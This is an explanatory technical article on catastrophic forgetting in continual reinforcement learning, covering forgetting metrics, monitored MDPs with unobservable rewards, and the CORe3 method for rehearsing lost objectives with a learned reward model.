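# Rehearsing Past Objectives with Learned Models When Their Rewards Are Gone

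## Background: how a trained agent loses a skill

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. If the scoring later changes and the agent trains for a while on something new, it often loses the skill it learned from the earlier scores. This loss, called catastrophic forgetting, is one of the main obstacles in continual reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes that field as the study of agents that meet a stream of changing tasks without starting over.

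One remedy is rehearsal, in which the agent keeps practising the old task while it learns the new one. Practice requires rewards, and if the old task no longer provides them, learned models can substitute. A network can predict what reward an action would have earned, or what the action would lead to, and a generator can produce artificial samples of past experience. Whether such rehearsal works depends on three abilities that are easy to confuse: remembering how the world behaves, remembering what earned reward, and still being able to act well. An agent can lose one without losing the others. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports experiments in which a model of the environment held enough information to re-teach a task that the agent could no longer perform.

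### States, rewards and policies

Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for staying in its lane during its first months of training, and afterwards only for speed. At each moment the robot is in a *state*, s, which consists of its position, heading, speed and camera input. It takes an *action*, a, such as a small turn of the wheels, then arrives in a new state and receives a *reward*, r(s, a), which is a single number. For lane-keeping, the reward might be 1 for each step inside the lane and 0 for each step outside.

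The robot has to collect reward over time, so the next step alone is a poor guide. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of the *return* from time t:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a robot that stays in its lane forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A robot that stays in its lane for five steps and then leaves it permanently has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1.

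A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in every state. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the robot follows its policy from there on. A second version, usually written q(s, a), also fixes the first action. Many agents learn a policy and a value function together, using two neural networks. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Graham, 2023) explains that the *actor* holds the policy and the *critic* estimates values, which steadies the actor's learning. In the lane-keeping months, a good critic outputs something near 10 when the robot is in the middle of its lane and less when a wheel nears the line. Training then shifts the actor towards actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate. Other agents, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), have no separate actor. A DQN learns q(s, a) and takes the action with the highest estimate.

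An *objective* is something the agent is meant to achieve, defined by a reward function. An agent may pursue several objectives at once, such as lane-keeping and speed. The *reward signal* is the stream of numbers that the environment or a human rater supplies during training. *Competence* is the return that the current policy earns on an objective, measured with the true reward. An experimenter can detect forgetting by testing lane-keeping long after the robot has stopped training on it.

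### How learning to go fast erases lane-keeping

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, often millions of numbers, and the same weights serve many purposes. For example, the weights that turn a camera image into an estimate of the road's edge help with steering under either objective. Training computes a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error (the *loss*) fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that forgetting happens because training changes weights that matter for task A to suit task B.

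The condition for damage is simple to write down. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, worked it out for image classifiers, but the arithmetic holds for any network that learns by gradient steps. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients of the old and new losses, and η the step size. One step on the new task changes the old loss by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \, \langle g_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{new}} \rangle$$

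where the angle brackets multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. Suppose the network has two weights, g_old = (2, 1), g_new = (−1, 1) and η = 0.1. The product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the step that improves speed raises the lane-keeping loss by about 0.1. Had the product been positive, practice at speed would have helped lane-keeping.

A robot that has mastered lane-keeping sits near the bottom of the old loss, where g_old is almost zero, so the first few steps of speed training barely affect its lane-keeping. As the weights move further in directions that matter for lane-keeping, the old loss curves upwards and its gradient grows. Restoring good lane-keeping then takes steps against that gradient, but the speed reward does not reflect the rise in the old loss. If the robot trained on both objectives together, the two gradients would add up and the weights would settle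 on a compromise. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that mixing the data of all tasks avoids forgetting for this reason.

*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a network loses skills because it is too small to hold several. The researchers used three tasks in DMLab, a set of simulated 3D environments. They trained a separate network on each task, one network on all three tasks simultaneously, and one network on the tasks in turn, in a repeating cycle. The total experience per task was the same in each case. On a task of finding objects, reward averaged over the whole run was 29.24 with separate networks, 32.35 with simultaneous training and 17.99 with sequential training. On a puzzle with keys and doors, the figures were 19.91, 20.56 and 10.87. Evidently, one network could hold all three skills, and the lower rewards were due to training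 on the tasks in turn.

Rolnick and colleagues use the result to separate forgetting from *interference*, a conflict between the tasks themselves. Interference makes it hard to learn to drive on the left and on the right at the same time, whereas forgetting happens to someone who learns to drive and then doesn't drive for years. The robot can have both problems. On a tight bend, the fastest line cuts across the lane marking, and no amount of memory removes that conflict. On a straight road, speed and lane-keeping are compatible, so a robot that wanders there has forgotten. The three DMLab tasks showed hardly any interference, but this may not hold for objectives that reward opposite behaviour in the same state.

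### Measuring the loss

To measure forgetting, an experimenter tests competence on an objective right after the agent has trained on it, and again later. Give the robot a third objective, gentle braking, and scale all scores to run from 0 to 1. The results might look like this:

| Tested after training on | Lane-keeping | Speed | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | 0.90 | – | – |
| Speed | 0.40 | 0.80 | – |
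| Gentle braking | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

*Backward transfer*, in the definition of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, is the final score minus the score just after training, averaged over every task except the last:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Here T is the number of tasks and R_{j,i} is the score on task i after training on task j. The lane-keeping score fell by 0.60 and the speed score rose by 0.05, so backward transfer is (−0.60 + 0.05)/2 = −0.275, where a negative value means forgetting.

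Other conventions give different numbers for the same robot. Pan and colleagues measure forgetting as the drop in score but count any improvement as zero, so the small gain in speed cannot offset the loss. This gives (0.60 + 0)/2 = 0.30. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) and *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) count improvements and divide by the total number of tasks, including the last, which the robot has had no time to forget. This gives 0.55/3, or about 0.18. Terms also vary between papers, and *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) follows a usage in which "backward transfer" means improvements only. Forgetting scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the formulas match.

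All of these formulas use only measurements taken at the ends of training periods. In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) point out that a skill may collapse during later training and recover by the end without affecting these scores, and they add a measure based on the lowest return during that training. For a robot that delivers parcels while it learns, the lowest return probably matters most.

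A worse trap is the agent that never learned. If the robot scores 0.05 on lane-keeping after training and 0.05 a year later, its forgetting is zero. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) includes the general warning that a method which holds back learning of the current task can show high backward transfer and low final accuracy. Continual World, the benchmark of Wołczyk and colleagues, has a real case. A simulated robot arm worked through ten manipulation tasks twice over, with a million steps on each. Forgetting here is the average success rate just after training minus the average at the end, so adding it back to the final score recovers how well each method had learned in the first place:

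| Method | Success just after training | Success at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (no protection) | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Perfect Memory (keeps all past experience) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| EWC (penalises changes to important weights) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| PackNet (separate weights for each task) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning learned nearly every task but retained only the equivalent of about one solved task in twenty. Perfect Memory has a forgetting score close to EWC's, but only because it learned so little to begin with. A claim that a method prevents forgetting therefore can't be judged without the first two columns.

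### What an agent can keep besides its policy

Pan and colleagues sort methods for continual reinforcement learning by the kind of knowledge they store or transfer: policy, experience, dynamics or reward. In the examples above, it is the policy that degrades. There is a standard way to store each of the other three.

A *replay buffer* holds real past experience, typically as records of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the state that followed. Most modern agents have one, but they usually don't rehearse earlier tasks with it, because it is small compared with the length of training and fills up with the current task. Poole and colleagues therefore treat it as short-term memory and distinguish it from a second, *rehearsal* buffer that keeps samples from many tasks.

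A *reward model* is a network that predicts the reward for a given state and action. While the lane-keeping reward is still available, the robot's engineers can train one to predict the recorded rewards. After the reward is gone, they can use the model to estimate rewards in states that were never scored.

A *world model* predicts what follows an action. In the textbook definition that Khetarpal and colleagues give, a model of the environment includes both the probabilities of the next state and the expected reward. Many learned world models also predict whether the episode ends. The agent can then train on *imagined rollouts*, sequences of states, actions and rewards that the model generates without any driving. However, a world model can predict motion without predicting reward. Such a model can predict that turning the wheel will put the robot over the line, but it has no information about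 whether crossing the line was ever penalized.

### Rehearsal and its rivals

Plain rehearsal means storing old examples and training on them alongside the new ones. The usual objection is that the memory required grows with the number of tasks, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues call impractical when there are many. In some fields, such as medicine, privacy rules may also forbid keeping the data. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a way around this called *pseudo-rehearsal*, which Atkinson, McCane and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pseudo-Rehearsal*. Before the new training begins, one feeds random inputs to the trained network and records its outputs. Training on these pairs alongside the new data teaches the network the new task while keeping its responses to the random inputs the same. For the robot, that would mean pairing random sensor readings with the lane-keeping network's responses to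 them. The procedure needs no old data and no reward. It also preserves the old network's mistakes along with its skills, because the old network is the only source of the targets. It fails on images because random pixels almost never resemble a road, so later versions train a generator to produce plausible inputs.

Two other approaches protect weights instead of rehearsing old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), developed by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, penalizes moving each weight away from its old value, in proportion to an estimate of how much that weight mattered to the old task. In tests on sets of ten Atari games, each game's score was capped at 1, which represented human level, so the maximum total was 10. An unprotected agent's total stayed below 1, while agents with EWC learned to play several games.

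The other approach gives each task its own parameters. PackNet does this within a single network by pruning it, freezing the weights that one task needs and leaving the rest for later tasks. This prevents forgetting by design, as do most of the methods in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but it also prevents later learning from improving a frozen skill. The agent must also know which task it is facing, and PackNet requires the number of tasks in advance.

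CLEAR, from Rolnick and colleagues, rehearses real experience. Half of each training batch is new and half comes from the buffer. On the replayed half, an extra penalty keeps the policy and value estimates close to what they were when that experience was recorded. On the DMLab cycle, CLEAR scored 31.40 on the object-finding task and 18.13 on the puzzle, close to the scores from training on the tasks simultaneously. Cutting the buffer tenfold barely changed the puzzle score (18.21 against 18.07), which weakens the objection about memory, at least for three tasks.

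Researchers have not settled why replay did so well there and so badly in Continual World. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect the critic, which in their set-up had to serve old and new tasks at once. The extra penalty in CLEAR can't be the whole explanation, because the method still reached 28.66 and 16.63 without it. Poole and colleagues, working with DQNs, got better results by regularly refreshing the stored value estimates for the task in training, so stale targets may be part of the problem. Whatever the explanation, CLEAR depends on records that already contain their rewards. The robot's observations from its months of speed training have no lane-keeping scores, and a replay buffer cannot supply them.

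## What it means for an objective to stop supplying reward

Suppose that a sensor under the robot's chassis measures the distance to the lane markings, and software turns each measurement into a lane-keeping score of 1 or 0. After some months the sensor fails and the scores stop. The robot still has its camera, so it perceives the road as well as before, and its owners still want it to stay in its lane. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives almost the same example, in which a self-driving car whose lane sensors have run out of power must still keep to the middle lane for some of its passengers.

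Human ratings can end in the same way. The owners might hire people for three months to score how considerately the robot passes pedestrians. After the contract expires, pedestrians still dislike a robot that brushes past them. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a supervisor who leaves. The task stays the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

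In both cases the reward function r_i of objective i does not change, but from some time T onwards the agent receives no number for it:

$$\hat r_{i,t} = \begin{cases} r_i(s_t, a_t) & \text{if } t < T \\ \bot & \text{if } t \ge T \end{cases}$$

Here r̂ is the reward the agent receives, and ⊥ stands for an unobserved reward. Competence on the objective is still the return under r_i, and it still counts. Li and colleagues give their agent rewards only for the current task's objectives, then evaluate it on every objective it has met so far.

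The symbol ⊥ means that a score is missing, whereas a lane-keeping score of 0 means that the robot is outside its lane. If engineers filled in a 0 for every missing score, the robot's value estimates for lane-keeping would sink towards 0 for every action, as if it were outside its lane whatever it did. Skipping the missing scores avoids this error, but then nothing corrects the damage from speed training.

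### Dropped, revised, rare and expensive rewards

If the owners decide that lane-keeping no longer matters, forgetting it does no harm. The robot's data would look the same if a sensor had broken, because the scores stop in both cases, so somebody has to tell the robot or its engineers which has happened.

A revised reward is also different from a missing one. Suppose a new rule requires delivery robots to keep to the right-hand edge of the lane. The robots still receive scores, but for different behavior, and a model of the old scores would train them to break the rule. Rehearsal helps with a missing reward only because the old scores would still be correct.

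Rare reward is an exploration problem. A robot that earns 1 for each delivered parcel may receive thousands of zeros between deliveries, but each zero is a true score. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes sparse rewards from unobservable ones on this basis, since an agent in a sparse-reward problem can observe every reward, even though few are informative.

When an objective stops supplying reward, the agent can't observe that reward even by paying for it. This differs from active reinforcement learning, which *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) defines as a setting where the agent observes reward only if it pays a cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes that take expensive medical tests to measure. The agent then has to work out which rewards are worth the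 cost of observing.

Research on choosing which rewards to observe is useful to engineers who know that a reward signal is about to end. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a fixed set of recorded experience and a limited number of reward labels for the states in it. No simple rule for choosing which states to label was best on every task. In a world of two rooms joined by a bottleneck, labelling 70% of the states at random produced a return of 0.9 out of 1, while favouring the most visited states produced 0.5. On a cliff-walking task with 30% of states labelled, random choice produced a return of about −1,275, compared with −93 for favouring states that the partly trained policy visited.

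The best selections covered states on high-return routes and, where chance could knock the agent off course, nearby states from which it could recover. They also included penalty states early on. In the last weeks of a rating contract, this would mean collecting scores for near misses with pedestrians as well as for smooth passes. However, Chaudhari and colleagues' set-up rules out fitting a reward model, so it remains open whether the same labels would train one best.

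### When the agent can influence what it sees

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of an agent's environment, with its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A *Monitored Markov decision process* (Mon-MDP) adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor has its own state, such as the battery level of a measuring device or the location of a human expert, and the agent's actions may change it. The agent should maximise all the rewards, including those it does not see.

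In an example from *Beyond Optimism*, an agent can press a button to turn on monitoring, which lets it see its rewards but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell with monitoring off and collect a reward the agent doesn't see, but the agent must first press the button to learn this policy.

A dead sensor is a monitor that has switched off permanently. The robot may have seen the scores for some manoeuvres before the failure, but it will never see the rest. Kazemipour and colleagues call a Mon-MDP unsolvable if some rewards are never observable, because many reward functions then fit everything the agent can observe, and the best policy may differ between them. They instead assume the lowest possible reward wherever the agent has never observed one, and find the best policy under that assumption. The robot would treat every manoeuvre the sensor never scored as if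 it left the lane. This is safe but can be wasteful, since an unscored manoeuvre may be good.

Their algorithm spends some episodes looking for unseen rewards and the others maximising return. It beat the previous best method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. They also proved a limit on how many steps the agent can spend behaving poorly. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward, so it is 20 times larger when ρ is one in twenty than when rewards are always observed. The agent has to do all of this exploration while the sensor works.

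The algorithm also counts visits to each state, which doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because no two images are identical. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the table of observed rewards with a neural reward model. They simulated a robot that waters eight plants in a room with more than 10²¹ possible states. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one and could give up 0.2 per step to observe its rewards. With the reward model, a DQN came close to the best possible return and soon stopped observing its rewards. A DQN that treated missing rewards as zero kept observing all the time, and one that skipped them observed whenever it watered a plant.

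In another test, the robot saw scores only in the left half of the room. It learned to water plants properly in both halves, although this problem is considered unsolvable when every state is treated separately. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one lost the robot 1 point that it never saw. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants because its model treated the unfamiliar object like a familiar one. The model's squared error was over two billion times larger in the unmonitored half, mostly because its predictions in the monitored half were near-perfect.

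Mohammedalamen and Bowling reduced such mistakes with a cautious policy. They trained 500 reward models and optimised the policy for the worst of ten drawn at random. With a single reward model, the robot had watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode. With the cautious policy, it did so less than once per episode, without neglecting the ordinary plants.

### What survives when the signal stops

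Which kind of rehearsal is possible depends on what the engineers still have:

| What survives | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the environment, and a reward model | Reward-model rehearsal: the robot keeps driving, and the model supplies lane-keeping scores | New driving may reach states that the model cannot score correctly |
| Stored experience with its rewards | Direct replay, or late training of a reward model or world model | The records cover only what earlier policies did |
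| Only trained models | Imagined rollouts from a world model, or generative replay | No real data remain to correct the models' errors |
| Nothing | No rehearsal | The owners must repair the sensor or hire new raters |

The method of Li and colleagues needs only the environment and a reward model. They empty the replay buffer at the start of each task, but the agent keeps acting in the same environment. The reward model scores this new experience on the old objectives.

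Access to the environment is not enough to rehearse the old objective, because further driving doesn't show what the lane sensor would have reported. The engineers must train the reward model before the signal stops, or later from records made while it lasted. They can train a world model of the robot's motion after the signal stops, because driving still provides the data for it. A reward model also needs states to score, so if only trained models remain, a world model or a generator must supply them.

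The old policy network is also a trained model, and pseudo-rehearsal can generate targets from it. The last row of the table therefore describes a robot whose engineers kept no copy of the old policy and whose current policy has already lost the skill. If they also have no record of the rewards, this is close to what Mohammedalamen and Bowling call a hopeless Mon-MDP, in which every policy is optimal under some reward function that fits the observations.

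### Why not freeze the old policy?

When the sensor first fails, the robot can still keep its lane. The engineers could copy its policy, never train the copy again, and switch to it whenever lane-keeping matters. This would be hard to improve on if the robot pursued only one objective at a time, knew which one applied, and drove on unchanged roads.

The trouble starts when one action has to serve both objectives. Suppose the robot can take three lines through a tight bend, with these scores:

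| Line through the bend | Lane-keeping | Speed | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Close to the marking | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Across the marking | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

A frozen lane-keeping policy drives in the middle of the lane, and a policy trained only for speed cuts across the marking. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average of 0.55. Driving close to the marking is better than either, but neither policy would choose it. It is the best choice whenever lane-keeping has a weight between about 0.27 and 0.71 and speed has the remaining weight.

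To find the compromise, the robot needs an estimate of how well the line close to the marking would score on lane-keeping. A policy stores which action to take, but may hold almost no information about how good the second-best action was. A reward model can provide the estimate. Li and colleagues use theirs to train one policy that takes the weights as an input, so the same car can hurry for one passenger and drive gently for another.

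Freezing the old critic as well would provide estimates of return, but they assume that the robot will go back to pure lane-keeping after this bend. With γ = 0.9, the critic estimates a return near 10 from the middle of the lane, whereas a robot that compromises at every step and earns 0.8 each time gets only 8. Correcting the estimate would require new lane-keeping scores, which are no longer available.

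Some multi-objective policies need the reward signal even after training ends. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, consider an agent whose utility in each episode is the smaller of its two total rewards. The first step gives either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability, and at the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards. If it observed the first reward, it can pick the other one and finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. If it didn't, it has to guess, and half the time it finishes with (8, 0) or (0, 8), for a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

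The policy therefore needs the rewards collected so far as an input, so a frozen copy stops working properly when the sensor fails. This problem arises with non-linear utilities such as this minimum, but not with a fixed weighted sum, as in the example of the bend, or in an environment where reaching a given state always implies the same past rewards.

Vamplew and Foale propose a reward model as a substitute, but the agent has to start using it early. In their example, the model predicts the average first reward, (2, 2), which never occurs. If the agent learned its policy with true rewards and now receives this prediction, it has to guess again, with an average utility of 2. They then add another route that always ends with (3, 3). An agent trained with the reward model from the start would take that route and get a utility of 3. Engineers who expect to lose the reward signal should therefore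 train the policy on predicted rewards while the true ones are still available to fit the model.

*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) avoids rehearsal by keeping a separate policy for each objective. The policies bid for control, and the highest bidder chooses the actions for a fixed number of steps. Bids carry a penalty, so a policy benefits from bidding high only when control is valuable. When an objective appears or disappears, the system adds or removes a policy without changing the others.

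Shabadi and Mallik tested this on a simulated robot that feeds roaming cats before they wander off, where each cat is an objective. The score was the number of cats fed minus the number missed. The auction scored higher than the best single policy (51.8) when every bidder paid (72.5), but not when only the winner paid (49.4). A system trained with eight cats could also serve up to fourteen without further training.

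Those cats are interchangeable, so it is easy to add a copy of an existing policy, but lane-keeping and speed are different objectives. The policies learn to bid against each other during training, so a lane-keeping policy trained without a speed policy would probably need new training to bid sensibly against one, and that takes lane-keeping rewards. The auction also gives one policy control of each stretch of road. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that the robot may cross the room for one urgent cat when feeding a group would earn more reward. On the bend, the winning policy would pursue only its own objective and either take the middle of the lane or cut across the marking, so the better line between them would again go unused.

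## Rehearsing with a learned reward model

If the engineers trained a reward model before the lane sensor failed, the robot can keep driving while the model scores its lane-keeping. Li and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, CORe3 (Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal). It addresses *continual multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a problem they were the first to define formally, in which the set of rewarded objectives changes from task to task.

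### One reward per objective

At each step, a multi-objective agent receives a *reward vector*, which has one entry per objective, instead of the single number an ordinary agent receives. If the robot takes the path close to the marking through a tight bend, its vector is (0.8, 0.7), with 0.8 for lane-keeping and 0.7 for speed.

A user expresses a preference as a list of weights, ω, which are at least 0 and add up to 1. The policy takes the weights as an input, and training aims to make it the best policy for every possible choice of weights:

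$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_i \omega_i J_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every } \omega$$

Here J_i(π) is the expected return of policy π on objective i.

Making the weights an input also lets the network handle contradictory objectives. One of Li and colleagues' simulated robots has to learn to move both forward and backward. A network given only the robot's state can't learn both, but the weights specify which direction the user wants.

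The list of objectives grows over time. Suppose the robot's first task rewards lane-keeping and gentle braking, and its second rewards speed and gentle braking. After the second task the robot has met three objectives, because braking counts once. If K_n is the set of objectives in task n, the robot's testers evaluate it on

$$K_n^{\text{all}} = K_1 \cup K_2 \cup \dots \cup K_n$$

but during task n it receives rewards only for K_n. The agent is told when the task changes and which objective each reward belongs to.

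### Two networks that grow

CORe3 trains a value network and a reward model. Each has a body shared across objectives, which extracts features from the inputs, and a small output layer, or *head*, for each objective. When a new objective appears, the algorithm adds a head to each network.

The value network takes a state, an action and the preference weights, and estimates the return on every objective. The list of weights gets longer as objectives accumulate, so a recurrent network first converts it to a fixed length. When there are only a few possible actions, the agent takes the one with the highest weighted value. For continuous actions, such as the angle of the wheels, the value network is the critic, and a separate actor learns to choose actions with high estimated value.

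The reward model has an extra head that predicts the next state. Li and colleagues added it to stabilise training and help the shared body capture how the environment works. The training loss for one step is

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \lVert s' - \hat s' \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \in K_n} \left(r_i - \hat R_i(s,a)\right)^2$$

where ŝ′ is the predicted next state and R̂_i is the predicted reward for objective i. The sum covers only the current task's objectives, because there are no true rewards to compare the other predictions with. The old reward heads therefore stay as they were, although training still changes the shared body beneath them and may distort their outputs.

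Vamplew and Foale point out that fitting such a model is easier than most reward modelling because the model can learn directly from the true rewards the agent has received. Researchers usually have to infer a reward function from demonstrations or from people's choices between behaviours.

### The training loop

At the start of each task, CORe3 empties the replay buffer and adds heads for any new objectives. It then repeats the following steps until the task ends:

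1. Draw random preference weights over all the objectives met so far, act according to them, and store each state, action, observed reward and next state.
2. Train the reward model on the stored steps, using the rewards that the agent observed.
3. Draw a batch of stored steps and fill in each missing reward with the model's prediction. Where a true reward exists, keep it.
4. Train the value network on the completed reward vectors, and the actor too if there is one.

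Written out, the completed reward for objective i is

$$\tilde r_i = \begin{cases} r_i(s,a) & \text{if } i \in K_n \\ \hat R_i(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the value network's training target is

$$y = \tilde r + \gamma\, Q(s', a', \omega), \qquad a' = \arg\max_a \; \omega \cdot Q(s', a, \omega)$$

where Q is the vector of estimated returns. A slightly older copy of the value network supplies the estimates on the right-hand side, a common way to keep the target from shifting at every update.

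### One transition by hand

Suppose the lane sensor has failed, the speed reward still arrives, and the road is an endless series of tight bends. The discount factor is 0.9 and the weights are equal. The robot takes the line close to the marking and receives (⊥, 0.7). The reward model predicts 0.78 for lane-keeping, below the true value of 0.8, so the completed vector is (0.78, 0.7).

The older copy of the value network then gives these estimates for the next bend:

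| Line through the next bend | Lane-keeping return | Speed return | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 8.2 | 6.5 | 7.35 |
| Close to the marking | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.50 |
| Across the marking | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.25 |

The line close to the marking has the highest weighted value, so a′ is that line and the target is

$$y = (0.78 + 0.9 \times 8.0,\;\; 0.7 + 0.9 \times 7.0) = (7.98,\; 7.00)$$

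Suppose speed training has disturbed the shared weights, and the network estimates (6.5, 6.9) for the step the robot just took. The errors are 1.48 for lane-keeping and 0.10 for speed, and their squares sum to about 2.20. Almost all of this comes from lane-keeping, so the update mainly corrects the lane-keeping estimate, even though no lane-keeping reward has arrived. If the engineers had skipped the missing reward, only the speed error would have trained the network.

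Both entries of the target use the same next action, so the lane-keeping entry estimates how much lane-keeping reward the robot will earn if it keeps compromising. This estimate is about 8, while a frozen lane-keeping critic would give 10.

### Old data can go, but the road has to stay

Because CORe3 deletes the old task's experience, the robot must still be able to visit situations where the old objectives matter. A robot that moved to a warehouse without lanes could not practise lane-keeping there, however good its reward model was.

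The random preference weights in step 1 help the robot keep practicing lane-keeping. If it always drove for speed, its new experience would be mostly fast paths across the lane marking, and the model would score those paths repeatedly. With two objectives and uniformly random weights, lane-keeping has a weight above 0.9 about a tenth of the time. The robot then drives much as it did when the sensor worked, and collects new experience of staying in its lane.

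The reward model also has a head that predicts the next state, which makes it a simple world model, but CORe3 trains the agent only on states from the real environment, not on predicted ones. Models supply only the old rewards and the agent's usual value estimates.

### Scoring a whole set of trade-offs

One return isn't enough to judge an agent that takes preferences as an input, so Li and colleagues test it with many random preferences and record the return on each objective. They discard a result if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining results approximate the *Pareto front*, the set of best possible trade-offs.

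*Hypervolume*, their main measure, is the size of the region between the front and a fixed reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. We can treat the scores for the three lines through the bend as returns and use (0, 0) as the reference point. The middle of the lane gives (1.0, 0.2), the line close to the marking gives (0.8, 0.7) and the line across it gives (0.0, 1.0). Together they cover an area of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. A robot that knew only the two extreme lines would score 0.20, so finding the compromise triples the hypervolume.

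*Sparsity* measures the gaps in the front. Sorting the results by each objective and adding up the squared differences between neighbours gives a total for that objective. Sparsity is the sum of these totals divided by the number of results minus one. The three lines give (0.68 + 0.34)/2 = 0.51, whereas the two extremes alone give 1.64. Lower is better, but only between fronts with similar hypervolume, since a cluster of equally bad results also has low sparsity.

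To measure forgetting, Li and colleagues compute the hypervolume on each task's own objectives right after training on that task, and again after every later task. They define backward transfer as the average relative change. A value of −0.40 means hypervolume on old tasks was on average 40% below its original level. This definition also differs from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula, which uses absolute changes and only the final test.

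### The experiments

Li and colleagues built four benchmarks from existing multi-objective environments. In Fruit Tree Navigation, an agent walks from the root of a binary tree to a leaf and receives amounts of six nutrients. In Grid, an agent moves through a simple map with five goal positions and earns reward for getting closer to them. Ant is a simulated robot that must save energy and move in each of four directions. Hopper is a one-legged robot that must save energy, move forward, move backward, jump high and stay low.

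Each benchmark was a sequence of five tasks with two objectives per task. Training lasted 100,000 steps per task in Fruit Tree Navigation and 500,000 in the others. Li and colleagues ran every method with five random seeds. They compared CORe3 with EWC, which protects important weights, with CLEAR, which replays stored experience, and with two variants of CORe3. *Fine-tuning* uses the same growing value network but ignores objectives whose rewards are missing. The *oracle* receives the true rewards for old objectives instead of predicted ones.

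In the results below, hypervolume and sparsity are scaled so that fine-tuning scores 1:

| Measure | Benchmark | Fine-tuning | EWC | CLEAR | CORe3 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | Fruit Tree | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| | Grid | 1.00 | 2.26 | 4.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| | Ant | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| | Hopper | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.03 | 8.23 | 7.84 |
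| Sparsity (lower is better) | Fruit Tree | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| | Grid | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| | Ant | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.06 |
| | Hopper | 1.00 | 4.76 | 7.59 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Backward transfer (higher is better) | Fruit Tree | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| | Grid | −0.44 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| | Ant | −0.27 | −0.35 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
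| | Hopper | −0.40 | −0.37 | −0.38 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Fine-tuning is CORe3 without the reward model, so comparing the two is the most direct test of rehearsal. Adding the model improved hypervolume and backward transfer on every benchmark, though only barely in Fruit Tree Navigation. In one Ant task, the reward for moving in one direction stopped while the task's other reward continued. The return for the unrewarded direction then fell by about half with fine-tuning but kept rising with CORe3.

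Comparing CORe3 with the oracle shows how much the agent lost by using predicted rewards. In Grid, CORe3 achieved nearly all of the oracle's improvement over fine-tuning. In Ant it achieved about two-thirds (0.89 out of 1.30), so predicted rewards were a noticeably worse substitute there. CORe3 had a higher hypervolume than the oracle in Hopper, but the difference is well within the variation between runs and doesn't show that predicted rewards are better than true ones.

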